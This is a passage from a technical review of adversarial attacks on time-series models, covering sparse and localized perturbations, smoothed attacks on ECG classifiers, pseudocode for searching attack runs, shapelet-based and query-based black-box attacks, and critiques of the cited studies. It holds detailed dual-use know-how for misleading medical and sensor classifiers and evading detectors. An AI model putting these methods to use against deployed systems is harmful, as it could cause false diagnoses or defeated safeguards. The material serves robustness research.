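A short burst has a broad spectrum because each wave runs through the whole window, so it takes many waves to add up inside the altered steps and cancel everywhere else. If the attacker alters k consecutive steps, F(f) has the same magnitude as a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 in e^(−2πif/T), which has at most k − 1 zeros. A four-step perturbation of a 128-step series therefore has at least 125 nonzero Fourier coefficients out of 128, whatever values the attacker chooses.

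Many of those coefficients can still be small, and tapering the edges of the burst makes the high-frequency ones smaller. If the attacker replaces the flat block with heights in the ratio ½ : 1 : 1 : ½ and keeps the same ℓ2 norm, the peak rises from 0.57 to 0.72, while the largest jump falls from 0.57 to 0.36. The share of the energy above 32 cycles falls from 7.6% to 1.0%, although the main part of the spectrum becomes slightly wider, with its first zero moving from 32 cycles to about 43.

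Tapering makes the attack somewhat weaker. On a linear model that weights the four steps equally, the tapered burst shifts the output 5% less than a flat block of the same ℓ2 norm, and 25% less than a flat block under the same amplitude cap. The attacker could instead keep four steps at full height and add a ramp on each side, but that would increase k.

A short burst stands out more in a smooth signal than in one with sharp edges. A smooth signal has little energy at high frequencies, so the burst's sharp edges add energy there, and a filter that removes high frequencies would blunt the burst. An ECG already contains a sharp spike in every heartbeat, so a burst with similar edges would be less unusual.

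The high-pass filter that Gu and colleagues apply to their perturbations also conflicts with a small k. The filter removes the slowest quarter of the components, or 32 of them in a 128-step series. By a similar polynomial argument, any nonzero perturbation that lacks all 32 must alter at least 33 steps, whether or not they are adjacent.

An attacker who changes only a few frequencies of a time series changes most of its time steps. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), small edits to a few frequencies can produce large spikes in the series. The attack it describes edits the spectrum, and handles these spikes by choosing a time window separately and scaling the result to fit the amplitude cap.

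### Square waves and smoothed attacks on heart recordings

The gradient often has the same sign at many neighbouring time steps, so a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method stays at +ε for a while, then drops abruptly to −ε, like a square wave. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller updates of the same kind while keeping the total change at each time step within ±ε, often produces a similar pattern.

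Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD attacks on an ECG classifier left square waves that no heart would produce. The classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network. It sorted single-channel recordings, 9 to about 60 seconds long, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. To get rid of the square edges, Han and colleagues optimised an auxiliary series θ and added only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

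δ = ⅕ Σᵢ (θ ∗ Kᵢ).

The five Kᵢ are bell-shaped sets of weights that cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 steps. θ ∗ Kᵢ replaces every value of θ with a weighted average of the values around it. The smoothing takes place inside the optimisation, so the attack searches only among smooth changes.

The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two medical specialists then looked at 250 pairs, each an original recording and its altered version. On average, they put both recordings in the same class in 246.5 pairs. In another test, with 100 pairs for each attack, they correctly picked out the altered recording 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack.

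The two specialists scored 59% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%, so they could still detect some of the smoothed changes. But the test was easier than ordinary practice, where a doctor sees a single trace and has no particular reason to suspect tampering.

The attack didn't depend on precise values at particular steps. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered recording by adding random noise to the perturbation and smoothing it again, and the network misclassified all of them. However, all these perturbations were dense, so the experiments didn't test how well smoothing would hide a short burst. Smoothing also makes a burst longer, since the widest set of weights would spread a change at one step over 19 steps.

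Smoothed attacks still work on more recent ECG models. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, tested one on PTB-XL, a large public collection of ECGs. The attack lowered a classifier's F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, from 0.796 to 0.532. Smoothing the input before classification raised the score only to 0.541, presumably because the perturbation was already mostly smooth.

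*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to generate a dense perturbation in one pass, without computing the target model's gradients each time. During training, a smooth function keeps each change between −ε and +ε. The basic version of the finished attack replaces this function with the sign function, so it changes every step by exactly ε and the perturbation is still a square wave.

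### What people notice

Gu and colleagues disagree with Han and colleagues about which changes are easy to see. Gu's group regards slow components, such as a shift in level, as conspicuous and fast oscillation as easy to miss. Both groups were trying to improve on the same square waves, which have flat stretches made mostly of slow components and abrupt edges that require fast ones. Han's group smoothed away the edges, while Gu's group filtered out the flat stretches.

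In one of Gu and colleagues' comparisons on heart recordings, the filter cut the size of the perturbation's slow part from 5.39 to 2.41 without making the attack less successful. They treat this as evidence that the attack is harder to see, but a filter that removes slow components will reduce that measure almost by definition. Their other two measures are also calculated distances rather than human judgements.

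*Visual Stenography* (2025), a study of how people redraw noisy line charts, offers some indirect support for their view. Participants tended to reproduce trends, peaks and valleys faithfully but only loosely suggested the noise. An ordinary viewer might therefore be more likely to notice a burst that creates a new peak than a fine ripple of the same ℓ2 size. However, redrawing a chart is a different task from looking for tampering, and specialists have firmer expectations about what their signals should look like.

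An attacker may not need to hide a change if it looks like something real. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, argue that doctors dismiss fast jitter on an ECG as a technical fault, so they designed a smooth, visible perturbation that imitates disease. They use the same perturbation for every recording, with its energy below 15 cycles per second and a maximum size of 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the electrode. In 82% of attempts, it fooled the model they had used to compute it, and 90% of the successful attacks produced a false diagnosis of a heart attack. They say cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but they give no scores to compare with those from Han and colleagues' specialists.

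Jia and Liao also compared smoothing the perturbation during the optimisation with filtering it afterwards. Against a second model, the attack with built-in smoothing succeeded 58% of the time and the one with later filtering 17%. Against a third model, later filtering did slightly better, at 35% compared with 31%. The two attacks also used different optimisation algorithms, so the timing of the smoothing may not explain the whole difference.

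Hiding an attack from a machine is a separate problem. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to distinguish altered series from originals, and scored concealment as 1 minus the detector's F1 score. An ordinary dense attack scored 0.239 on average. An earlier attack that penalises jumps scored 0.641, and a new attack also designed to fool the detector scored 0.878. The new attack was somewhat less effective against the classifier, scoring 0.744 compared with 0.861 for the ordinary attack. The 0.878 probably overstates how well the new attack would evade a detector it wasn't designed to fool, because the same detector was used to guide the attack and to score it.

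### Which frequencies affect the model

Fast changes seem to mislead classifiers efficiently. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on slow components to an existing dense attack and tested it on five models across 128 datasets. The average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations fell by 30 to 44%, depending on the model, while success rates stayed the same or rose slightly. On one model, the size fell from 1.06 to 0.74, whereas a general penalty on ℓ2 size reduced it only to 0.94, though this difference may depend on the weight given to each penalty.

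This may partly explain why a short burst with sharp edges can work, since it has more energy at high frequencies than a slow change does. If so, tapering the burst could weaken the attack more than the linear calculation suggests, because tapering removes some of the fast components the classifier is sensitive to.

The difference is less clear for forecasting models. Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *FreIE* that virtually all the forecasting models they tested learned slow patterns before fast ones. We can't infer from this order how a model responds to fast disturbances, because one that learned fast patterns last might either ignore such disturbances or handle them badly.

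Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, suggest that fast noise can disrupt forecasts but may also expose the attack by spoiling a series' natural smoothness. Their attack adds a second term to the usual objective. This term penalises changes to the input's spectrum and rewards forecasts whose spectrum matches the attacker's target. In their tests, the target was a trajectory 10% above the true values. On electricity data, the average distance between one model's forecast and the target was 0.247 without an attack, 0.164 with the ordinary objective and 0.154 with the extra term. They also say the altered series looks less jagged, but base this on plots of a single example.

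A black-box attacker can use frequencies too. *TSFAdv* (2026) describes an attack that measures how sensitive a forecasting model is to changes in the strength and timing of waves at different frequencies, then uses the results to guide its search. With a budget of 200 queries, the attack improved by a median of 39% on a measure of distortion in the forecast's shape and by 26% on a measure of errors in its slope.

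These frequency-guided attacks change most or all time steps. An attacker who can change only a few consecutive steps can't concentrate on a few chosen frequencies in the same way, because a short run of changes affects nearly every frequency.

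## How are the steps and values found when the attacker has the model's gradients?

An attacker who may alter only k time steps has to decide which steps to change and what values to put there. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, separate the two decisions by writing the perturbation as a product. For a time series this becomes

δ(t, m) = z(t) × p(t, m).

The mask z(t) is 1 at the steps the attacker alters and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the size of each change. Once the mask is fixed, gradients make it fairly easy to find good values for p, but finding a good mask is harder.

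### Finding the values

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Baronov and colleagues still list it among the standard baselines for time series in 2026. The attacker starts from a small random perturbation and repeats the update

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(X + δ))).

L is the model's loss, which is high when the output is wrong, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign of the gradient gives the direction to move each value, and α is the size of the move. Π then replaces δ with the nearest permitted perturbation. Under an amplitude cap, Π clips each change to between −ε and +ε. A targeted attacker uses the same procedure to lower the loss for the desired label.

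If the mask is fixed, the attacker also resets δ to zero outside the chosen steps after each update. The problem is then an ordinary dense attack on a shorter input. PGD can still stop at a local optimum, so attackers often run it from several random starts.

The mask can't be improved by small moves in this way, since a step is either altered or not. Running PGD on every mask is impractical, because choosing 12 steps out of 128 gives 2.4 × 10¹⁶ masks. The steps also interact. For example, a model might respond only when two neighbouring readings are both high, so raising only one would do nothing. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest possible ℓ0 perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, and researchers have tested most of these only on images, where a pixel takes the place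 of a time step.

### Pruning a dense attack

The simplest shortcut is to run a dense attack, keep the k steps with the largest changes and restore the others. Some attacks on forecasters prune whole channels instead. Ranking steps by the size of their changes works badly with the fast gradient sign method, whose changes are all the same size, and PGD has a similar problem when many steps reach the cap. An attack with an ℓ2 limit gives a more useful ranking, as does multiplying each change by the gradient at that step. The remaining values also need another round of optimisation, because the dense attack chose them in combination with the changes that have since been removed.

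Carlini and Wagner's 2017 ℓ0 attack starts from a dense solution and gradually prunes it. In Croce and Hein's tests, it altered a median of 44 pixels in images of handwritten digits and 11 in small colour photographs, whereas their own black-box attack needed only 7 and 2. Starting from a dense solution evidently made Carlini and Wagner's attack alter far more pixels than necessary.

### Projecting onto k steps at every iteration

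PGD₀ applies Croce and Hein's projection after every gradient update, clipping the changes and keeping only the k pixels with the largest gain. If y(t, m) is the proposed change and c(t, m) is the clipped one, the gain at step t of a time series would be

φ(t) = Σₘ [y(t, m)² − (y(t, m) − c(t, m))²].

This projection is exact, but the search can easily get stuck. In a single-channel series, suppose one altered step has reached the cap, ε, and its gradient still points outward. An unaltered step starts every iteration from zero. By the formula, it can replace the altered step only if a single update moves it by more than ε plus the altered step's update. With a cap of 0.3 and an update of 0.01 at the altered step, the unaltered step would have to move by more than 0.31, which requires a gradient over 31 times as large. Larger updates make swaps easier but the values less precise.

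Zhong and Liu also found that PGD₀ tends to get trapped. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, gives every pixel a continuous score, including those it isn't altering. It updates the scores by gradient ascent and alters the k pixels with the highest scores. A pixel can therefore build up its score over many iterations before Sparse-PGD alters it. If the attack is still failing and the set of altered pixels hasn't changed for three iterations, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

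### Replacing the count with a smooth function

The ℓ0 norm gives a gradient-based method nothing to follow. Shrinking a change from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. The σ-zero attack, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces it with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each term is close to 1 for a large change and close to 0 for a tiny one. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Shrinking a change now always lowers the total a little.

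σ-zero adds this sum, divided by the number of input values, to a loss that is at least 1 while the model is still right and 0 once it is wrong. The search therefore concentrates first on causing an error and then on altering fewer values. Because the smooth function leaves many tiny changes behind, the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after a success and falls after a failure. After up to 1,000 iterations, the attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest altered values.

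Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on three image datasets. σ-zero counts individual values, so to count time steps in a multichannel series, an attack would need to replace δᵢ² with the sum of squared changes at each time step. Its settings are also meant for inputs between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3 means something different for a series on another scale. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approximation of the ℓ0 problem, also on images.

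A newer image attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), avoids both projection and smoothing. It always alters exactly k pixels and repeatedly proposes swapping some of them for others, with a random choice that favours pixels with promising gradients. It keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares it with the earlier attacks on nine image classifiers trained to resist dense attacks, with 20 of 1,024 pixels altered:

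| Attack | Images still classified correctly, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| σ-zero | 19–37% |
| PGD₀ | 15–30% |
| Sparse-PGD, basic version | 6–15% |
| GRS | 3–12% |

The comparison puts σ-zero at some disadvantage, because it searches for the fewest changes rather than the best use of a fixed 20. With 50 altered pixels on larger images, σ-zero did about as well as GRS on two of five models, while PGD₀ was far behind on all five. So how the attacks rank on one kind of image doesn't reliably predict how they rank on another, and predicting their ranking on time series would be harder still.

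One smooth count does have results on time series. Liu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*, use nearly the same function as σ-zero, with σ² in place of σ. Their method, ASLO, lowers σ when the attack is improving and raises it otherwise. They attacked four neural networks on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. They also tried an ℓ1 penalty, the plain sum of absolute changes. The table gives the attack success rate and the average number of values changed by less than a millionth:

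| Model | ASLO: success | ASLO: values left almost unchanged | ℓ1: success | ℓ1: values left almost unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 59% | 14 | 60% | 11 |
| ResNet18 | 90% | 27 | 90% | 37 |
| MACNN | 40% | 221 | 38% | 242 |
| LSTM-FCN | 68% | 32 | 73% | 46 |

The ℓ1 penalty left more values unchanged than ASLO did on three of the four models. This isn't conclusive, because the two penalties measure different things but had the same weight, 0.00001. Most series in the archive have over a hundred steps, so the typical ASLO perturbation still altered most of the series on every model except MACNN. ASLO made successful perturbations smaller, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.57 on Inception compared with 0.65 for the ℓ1 penalty. It has no limit on k, and its results provide little evidence about attacks on a handful of steps.

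### Penalising whole time steps

With several channels, a penalty on single values may spread the changes over many time steps. The ℓ2,1 norm avoids this by treating each time step as a group:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = Σₜ √(Σₘ δ(t, m)²).

Changing one channel by 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.3. Changing a second channel by 0.3 raises the penalty to 0.42 at the same step or 0.6 at a different step, so the attacker has a reason to reuse steps already altered. The penalty's gradient also stays the same size as a step's change shrinks, so changes that contribute little to the attack can fall to zero. Under an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, the gradient shrinks along with the change, which leaves many small changes.

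The ℓ2,1 norm still depends on the size of the changes as well as their number. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) instead penalises the exact number of altered groups and caps the amplitude of the changes. If each group were a time step, the number of altered groups would be k.

*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) used the ℓ2,1 norm as a penalty, with each frame as one group, to attack networks that recognise actions in video. These networks processed frames with a convolutional network, then passed the results to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. The penalty concentrated the changes in the early frames, and the memory carried their effect forward, so the network also mislabelled later frames that the attack had barely changed.

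Wei and his co-authors then added a mask that confined the changes to the first few frames, which makes the perturbation localized. The videos had 40 frames:

| Frames altered | Videos misclassified | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Attacking one frame required changes about 28 times as large as those needed when attacking all 40, though the examples shown still looked unaltered. A video frame contains thousands of pixels, but a time step may contain a single number, so an attacker who alters one time step is far less able to produce a large effect by combining many small changes.

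Once the mask had set which frames could change, an ordinary ℓ2 penalty worked better than the ℓ2,1 norm, which kept removing frames the attacker was free to use. Altering early frames works especially well against recurrent networks. In a related test that altered the first 20 frames, the attack fooled three recurrent networks on 95 to 100% of videos and a network that averaged over frames on 87%.

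The ℓ2,1 norm doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so without a mask it can't favour adjacent ones. Two image attacks address this with overlapping groups of pixels. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) slides a small window over the image and adds up the ℓ2 norms of the changes inside the window at each position. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth penalty that adds roughly 1 for every window containing any change.

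On a time series with five-step windows that move one step at a time, 12 adjacent changes would touch 16 windows, while 12 changes spaced at least five steps apart would touch 60. The penalty for the spaced changes would be nearly four times as large, which strongly favours grouping, though the optimiser may still produce two or three runs of changes rather than one. Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success on two image datasets.

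In one variant of Sparse-PGD, the attacker supplies a pattern that sets the shape of the altered region, and the method searches for places to put it. On a time series, a pattern of k consecutive steps with only one placement allowed would produce a single unbroken run of altered steps.

### Searching over unbroken runs

In the localized case, the attacker doesn't need a penalty at all, because a series has only T − k + 1 unbroken runs of length k. A simple search scores every run using one gradient, then applies PGD to the most promising ones:

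```
g ← gradient of L at X
for each step t:
    a(t) ← sum of |g(t, m)| over all channels m
for each start s from 1 to T − k + 1:
    score(s) ← a(s) + a(s+1) + … + a(s+k−1)
choose the b best starts, at least k/2 steps apart
for each chosen start s:
    δ ← random values between −ε and +ε in steps s to s+k−1,
        zero everywhere else
    repeat n times:
        δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of L at X + δ), inside the run only
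        clip δ to between −ε and +ε
        save δ if L(X + δ) is the highest loss so far
return the saved δ
```

The score uses the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. With an ℓ2 limit instead of the cap, the right score would be the square root of the sum of squared gradients.

The spacing rule matters because neighbouring runs share nearly all their steps. For k = 12, runs that start at steps 40 and 41 have 11 steps in common, so without the rule the five highest scores could easily come from almost the same location.

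With b = 5 and n = 20, the search computes 101 gradients. Applying PGD to all 117 runs of a 128-step series would take 2,340 gradients, which is slower but feasible for a small model. The shortcut is more useful for long series, large models or attacks that must keep up with live data.

Fink and colleagues give a rare example of a localized gradient attack on real sensor data. They chose the location themselves, selecting 16 consecutive positions of the classifier's sliding window on one recording from CERN. They then used gradients to find one perturbation that would mislead the classifier at as many of those positions as possible. The perturbation produced the false label "partial well" across the selected stretch. Each window can contain hundreds of steps, so the altered run may have been much longer than 16 steps.

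### When the gradient picks the wrong run

Gradient scores are less reliable for the large changes that an attacker limited to a few steps usually makes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a limit on the resulting error for a single pixel. The same argument for a run of k steps with M channels gives

|actual change in loss − predicted change| ≤ ½ λ k M ε²,

where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change inside the run. The predicted gain is proportional to ε, but the possible error is proportional to ε². Doubling the cap doubles the first and quadruples the second. The ranking of two runs is certain only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their possible errors.

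Ranking runs by gradient can fail when the loss saturates. Suppose raising every value in run A by d increases the loss by d, up to a maximum of 0.1, while doing the same in run B increases it by 0.6d without limit. A has the larger gradient, so it ranks first. If d is capped at 0.05, A is the better choice, because it increases the loss by 0.05 and B by only 0.03. If the cap is 0.3, B is better, because it increases the loss by 0.18 and A by only 0.1.

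The gradient can also miss a run completely. Many networks use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several responses. Consider a model whose loss is

max(u, 5v − 1),

where u depends on run A and v on run B. If u = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0. The loss doesn't respond to a small change in v, so run B gets a score of zero. But raising u by 0.3 takes the loss only to 0.8, while raising v by 0.3 takes it to 1.5.

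The measurements behind GRS suggest that such errors are common for large changes to images. On the nine classifiers in the earlier table, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of altering one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five models for larger images, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On two of those five, altering the top 0.1% of pixels by gradient score, the ones predicted to work best, made the model more confident of the correct class on average.

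The direction of the gradient was somewhat more reliable. A colour pixel has eight extreme values, and across the nine classifiers, the value given by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. Checking the true loss before accepting a change made the largest difference. When GRS accepted every proposed change without this check, the share of images on which the attack failed rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

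These pixels could take any value, so the changes were about as large as possible. The gradient should be a better guide under a tight amplitude cap on a time series. An attacker can also check it by taking each of the 117 runs in turn, moving every value in the run by ε in the direction of the gradient, and doing one forward pass. They can then rank the runs by their actual loss. If computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, the whole check takes about as much as computing 39 gradients.

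This check would find run B in the saturation example but not in the max-pooling one, where the gradient gives no direction. To find it there, the attacker could also try raising and lowering all the values in each run.

### Choosing a segment with shapelets

Gu and colleagues choose where to attack by looking at the data rather than the model's gradient. Their white-box attack, SFAttack, concentrates on shapelets. To test a candidate segment s, it finds the closest match to s in every series of the dataset D. It then splits the dataset into D₁, the series whose match is closer than some threshold, and D₂, the rest. The best shapelet has the highest information gain:

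E(D) − (|D₁|/|D|) E(D₁) − (|D₂|/|D|) E(D₂).

E is the entropy, which measures how mixed the classes are. It is 1 bit for two equally common classes, so a segment that separates them perfectly has a gain of 1 bit, and one that doesn't separate them at all has a gain of 0. SFAttack finds one shapelet for each class and attacks the corresponding interval.

The attack then runs for 10 iterations. In each one, it

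1. computes the gradient and separates the part inside the shapelet from the part outside;
2. scales both parts to an ℓ2 norm of 1, then multiplies the outside part by 0.1 and adds the two together;
3. applies a discrete cosine transform, which, like the Fourier transform, expresses the result as a sum of waves, and removes the slowest quarter of them;
4. converts the result back into a time series, restores its ℓ2 norm and adds a small multiple of it to the input.

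Before filtering, the shapelet receives about 99% of the squared size of each update. The loss steers the series toward a specific wrong class, which Gu and colleagues describe as the class of the most similar series with a different label. Their printed formula, however, would select the least similar one.

They tested SFAttack on heart recordings (ECG), hand gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme). The targets were two neural networks, TCN and InceptionTime, and MiniRocket, which feeds features from a small, fixed set of filters into a linear classifier. The table compares SFAttack with the best of six dense attacks on each measure:

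| Dataset | Model | SFAttack success | Highest dense success | SFAttack ℓ2 size | Smallest dense ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | TCN | 83% | 85% | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| ECG | InceptionTime | 83% | 84% | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| ECG | MiniRocket | 85% | 82% | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| UWave | TCN | 76% | 74% | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| UWave | InceptionTime | 75% | 76% | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| UWave | MiniRocket | 75% | 74% | 15.3 | 18.9 |
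| Phoneme | TCN | 90% | 87% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Phoneme | InceptionTime | 90% | 87% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Phoneme | MiniRocket | 92% | 91% | 4.6 | 5.8 |

SFAttack had the smallest perturbations in all nine comparisons and the highest success rate in six. The perturbation sizes are useful only for comparing the attacks. Gu and colleagues set an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, so the much larger sizes in the table can't be the norms of single perturbations on the same scale. They may be totals over many series.

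The success rates also need caution, because they can include series that the model already misclassified. This matters most for Phoneme, a 39-class dataset on which standard classifiers typically mislabel more than half the series without any attack.

SFAttack also alters far more than a few steps, even without counting the weak changes outside the shapelet. Its shapelet length ratio is 0.5, which apparently means that each shapelet covers half the series.

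That length also makes it hard to tell how much the choice of segment matters. When Gu and colleagues replaced the shapelets with random segments of the same length, the success rate on ECG with InceptionTime fell only from 82.6% to 81.9%, while the ℓ2 size rose from 13.3 to 15.3. But a random segment covering half of a series shares 50% to 75% of its steps, on average, with any other segment of that length. A random run of 12 steps out of 128 would usually miss a 12-step shapelet altogether, so the choice could matter much more in a short attack.

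Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking the shapelet is more effective than attacking the rest of the series. However, the proof assumes that the model gives the true class a higher probability after an attack on the shapelet than after an attack elsewhere, which would make the shapelet attack weaker. For small changes of a fixed ℓ2 size, the best segment to attack is the one with the largest gradient norm. This may not be the shapelet, because a shapelet separates the classes in the data, while the model may rely on a different part of the series.

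## How can a classifier be attacked when only its outputs are visible?

A black-box attacker can't compute the model's gradients, but can often estimate them by changing the input slightly and seeing how the output responds. This is easiest when each query returns a score, such as the probability of every class. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common kinds of score-based attack. One estimates the gradient, and the other tries random changes and keeps those that help. If the model returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, so the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label switches. This search often takes up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026).

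### Estimating a gradient from queries

Let r(X) be the model's score for the label the attacker wants. To find out how the score depends on the value at step t in channel m, the attacker adds a small amount η to that value alone and calculates

[r(X + η e(t, m)) − r(X)] / η,

where e(t, m) is 1 at that entry and 0 everywhere else. Ding and colleagues call this independent approximation. It is accurate when η is small, but it takes one query for each value and one for the unaltered series. Their UWave recordings of hand gestures have 945 values, so one gradient takes 946 queries. Commercial services often limit the number of queries or charge for them.

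Joint methods save queries by changing every value at once. One such method, SPSA, picks a random direction e in which each entry is +1 or −1. It multiplies the output's rate of change along e by e to get a rough estimate of the gradient, then averages the estimates from several directions. NES and AutoZOOM work similarly but use different kinds of random direction.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the weakness of joint methods with the function r = x₁ · x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the true gradient is (1, 3). In the direction (1, −1), the product changes at a rate of x₂ − x₁ = −2, and multiplying this rate by the direction gives an estimate of (−2, 2). The first entry has the wrong sign, so an attacker who relied on it would lower x₁ when they should raise it. Changing x₁ alone gives the correct first entry, 1.

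However, the example uses only one direction. The direction (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and the average of the two estimates is (1, 3), the exact gradient. The linear function x₁ + 3x₂ has the same gradient at this point and produces the same two wrong estimates, so the error has little to do with multiplication. When several inputs change together, the attacker sees only their combined effect, and separating the individual effects takes many directions.

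With 945 values, this noise is severe. Ding and colleagues set the joint methods' sample size to 100, which presumably means 100 directions per estimate. If all 945 derivatives were the same size, the typical error in each SPSA estimate would be about three times the derivative (√(944/100) ≈ 3.1), and the estimate would have the right sign only about 63% of the time. With 945 directions, this would rise to 84%, but independent approximation would need no more queries and have almost no error. Joint methods can still succeed because they make many updates with new directions, and the errors partly cancel.

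Ding and colleagues argue that joint estimates are especially poor for recurrent and self-attention networks, which multiply inputs together. Their measurements only partly support this. The error of the joint estimate was 2.3 times that of the independent one on both a recurrent and a convolutional network, and 4.5 times on a self-attention model. They also derive an upper bound on how badly a joint attack can go wrong. The bound is larger for models with steep gradients, but a high bound doesn't show that the actual error is large.

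### How BlackTreeS chooses its steps

Ding and colleagues' attack, BlackTreeS, uses independent estimates but avoids testing every value. It first searches for influential time steps, then estimates gradients only there. With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Divide the series into four regions. Add η to every value in one region and record the size of the change in the score, divided by η. Do the same for the other regions.
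2. Keep the 20 regions with the largest changes, or all of them if there are fewer than 20. Divide each into four and score the parts.
3. Repeat until the regions are single time steps, and keep the best 20.
4. Estimate the gradient at each of these steps independently.
5. Move the values there in the direction that favours the desired label, then query the model.
6. If the model still gives another label, start again from the altered series. Stop after a success, when no remaining step has much influence, or when the attack has altered more than 100 positions.

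A region's score can be misleading because it depends on the sum of the derivatives inside it. If raising one step helps the attacker and raising its neighbour hurts by the same amount, the region scores zero, even though both steps are worth attacking. Values in different channels can cancel in the same way. With these settings, though, the search discards nothing until it has divided a 315-step series into 64 regions of about five steps each, so cancellation matters only within those short stretches.

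Ding and colleagues measured how accurately the region scores identified the 50 time steps with the largest gradients. On three models, the region scores were 81 to 88% accurate, compared with 92 to 96% for independent estimates and 75 to 76% for joint ones. If accuracy here includes steps correctly left out, choosing 50 of the 315 steps at random would be about 73% accurate, so the joint estimates would be hardly better than guessing.

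The printed update rule caps each gradient estimate but not the total change to a time step. If the attack selects the same time step in several rounds, the total change could exceed the amplitude cap of 0.3 unless the software also enforces that cap.

### The query cost

Ding and colleagues say the number of queries in the tree search grows as K × D × log_D(T), where K is the number of regions kept and D is the number of parts into which each one splits. For UWave, with K = 20 and D = 4, the search takes

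4 + 16 + 64 + 80 = 164 queries,

plus up to 40 more because some of the last regions still contain two steps. Estimating the gradient at 20 steps with three channels takes another 60, and the unaltered series takes one. A full round therefore needs about 225 to 265 queries.

Testing all 945 values separately would take 946 queries per round, while the tree search takes 164 to 204. The reduction is smaller compared with testing each time step by shifting its three channels together, which takes 315 queries. The tree search is far more useful for long series. With 10,000 time steps, it would need fewer than 400 queries.

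Ding and colleagues imagine an attacker who applies for a loan and edits their recent transactions, and they suggest that "several queries" might be enough. But if each query is a loan application, the first round alone would require more than 200 applications, and the lender would have to reveal a numerical score each time. The attack is more plausible against an online service that accepts uploaded data, or for someone who has their own copy of a device. It doesn't suit a live signal, because the attacker can't submit hundreds of versions of a heartbeat that occurs once.

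### Results on gesture recordings

The UWave test set has 88 recordings and eight classes. Ding and colleagues attacked five small networks trained on 352 recordings, and counted a success when the model gave the label they had chosen. An autoencoder served as the detector. This is a neural network that compresses a series and reconstructs it, and the detector flags series that it reconstructs badly. The table compares BlackTreeS with AutoZOOM, the most successful black-box rival, and with PGD, which uses the true gradients:

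| Model | PGD: success | AutoZOOM: success | AutoZOOM: detected | BlackTreeS: success | BlackTreeS: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN (recurrent) | 22.7% | 18.2% | 90.9% | 26.1% | 9.1% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 21.6% | 19.3% | 90.9% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| CNN (convolutional) | 58.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.7% |
| TCN (convolutional) | 47.7% | 56.8% | 80.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| DynamicConv (self-attention) | 58.0% | 67.1% | 96.6% | 73.9% | 28.4% |
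| Average | 41.6% | 52.3% | 91.8% | 57.5% | 14.3% |

BlackTreeS succeeded only slightly more often than AutoZOOM. Across all five models, it succeeded in 253 of 440 attempts, compared with 230 for AutoZOOM. On each recurrent network, the difference was seven recordings.

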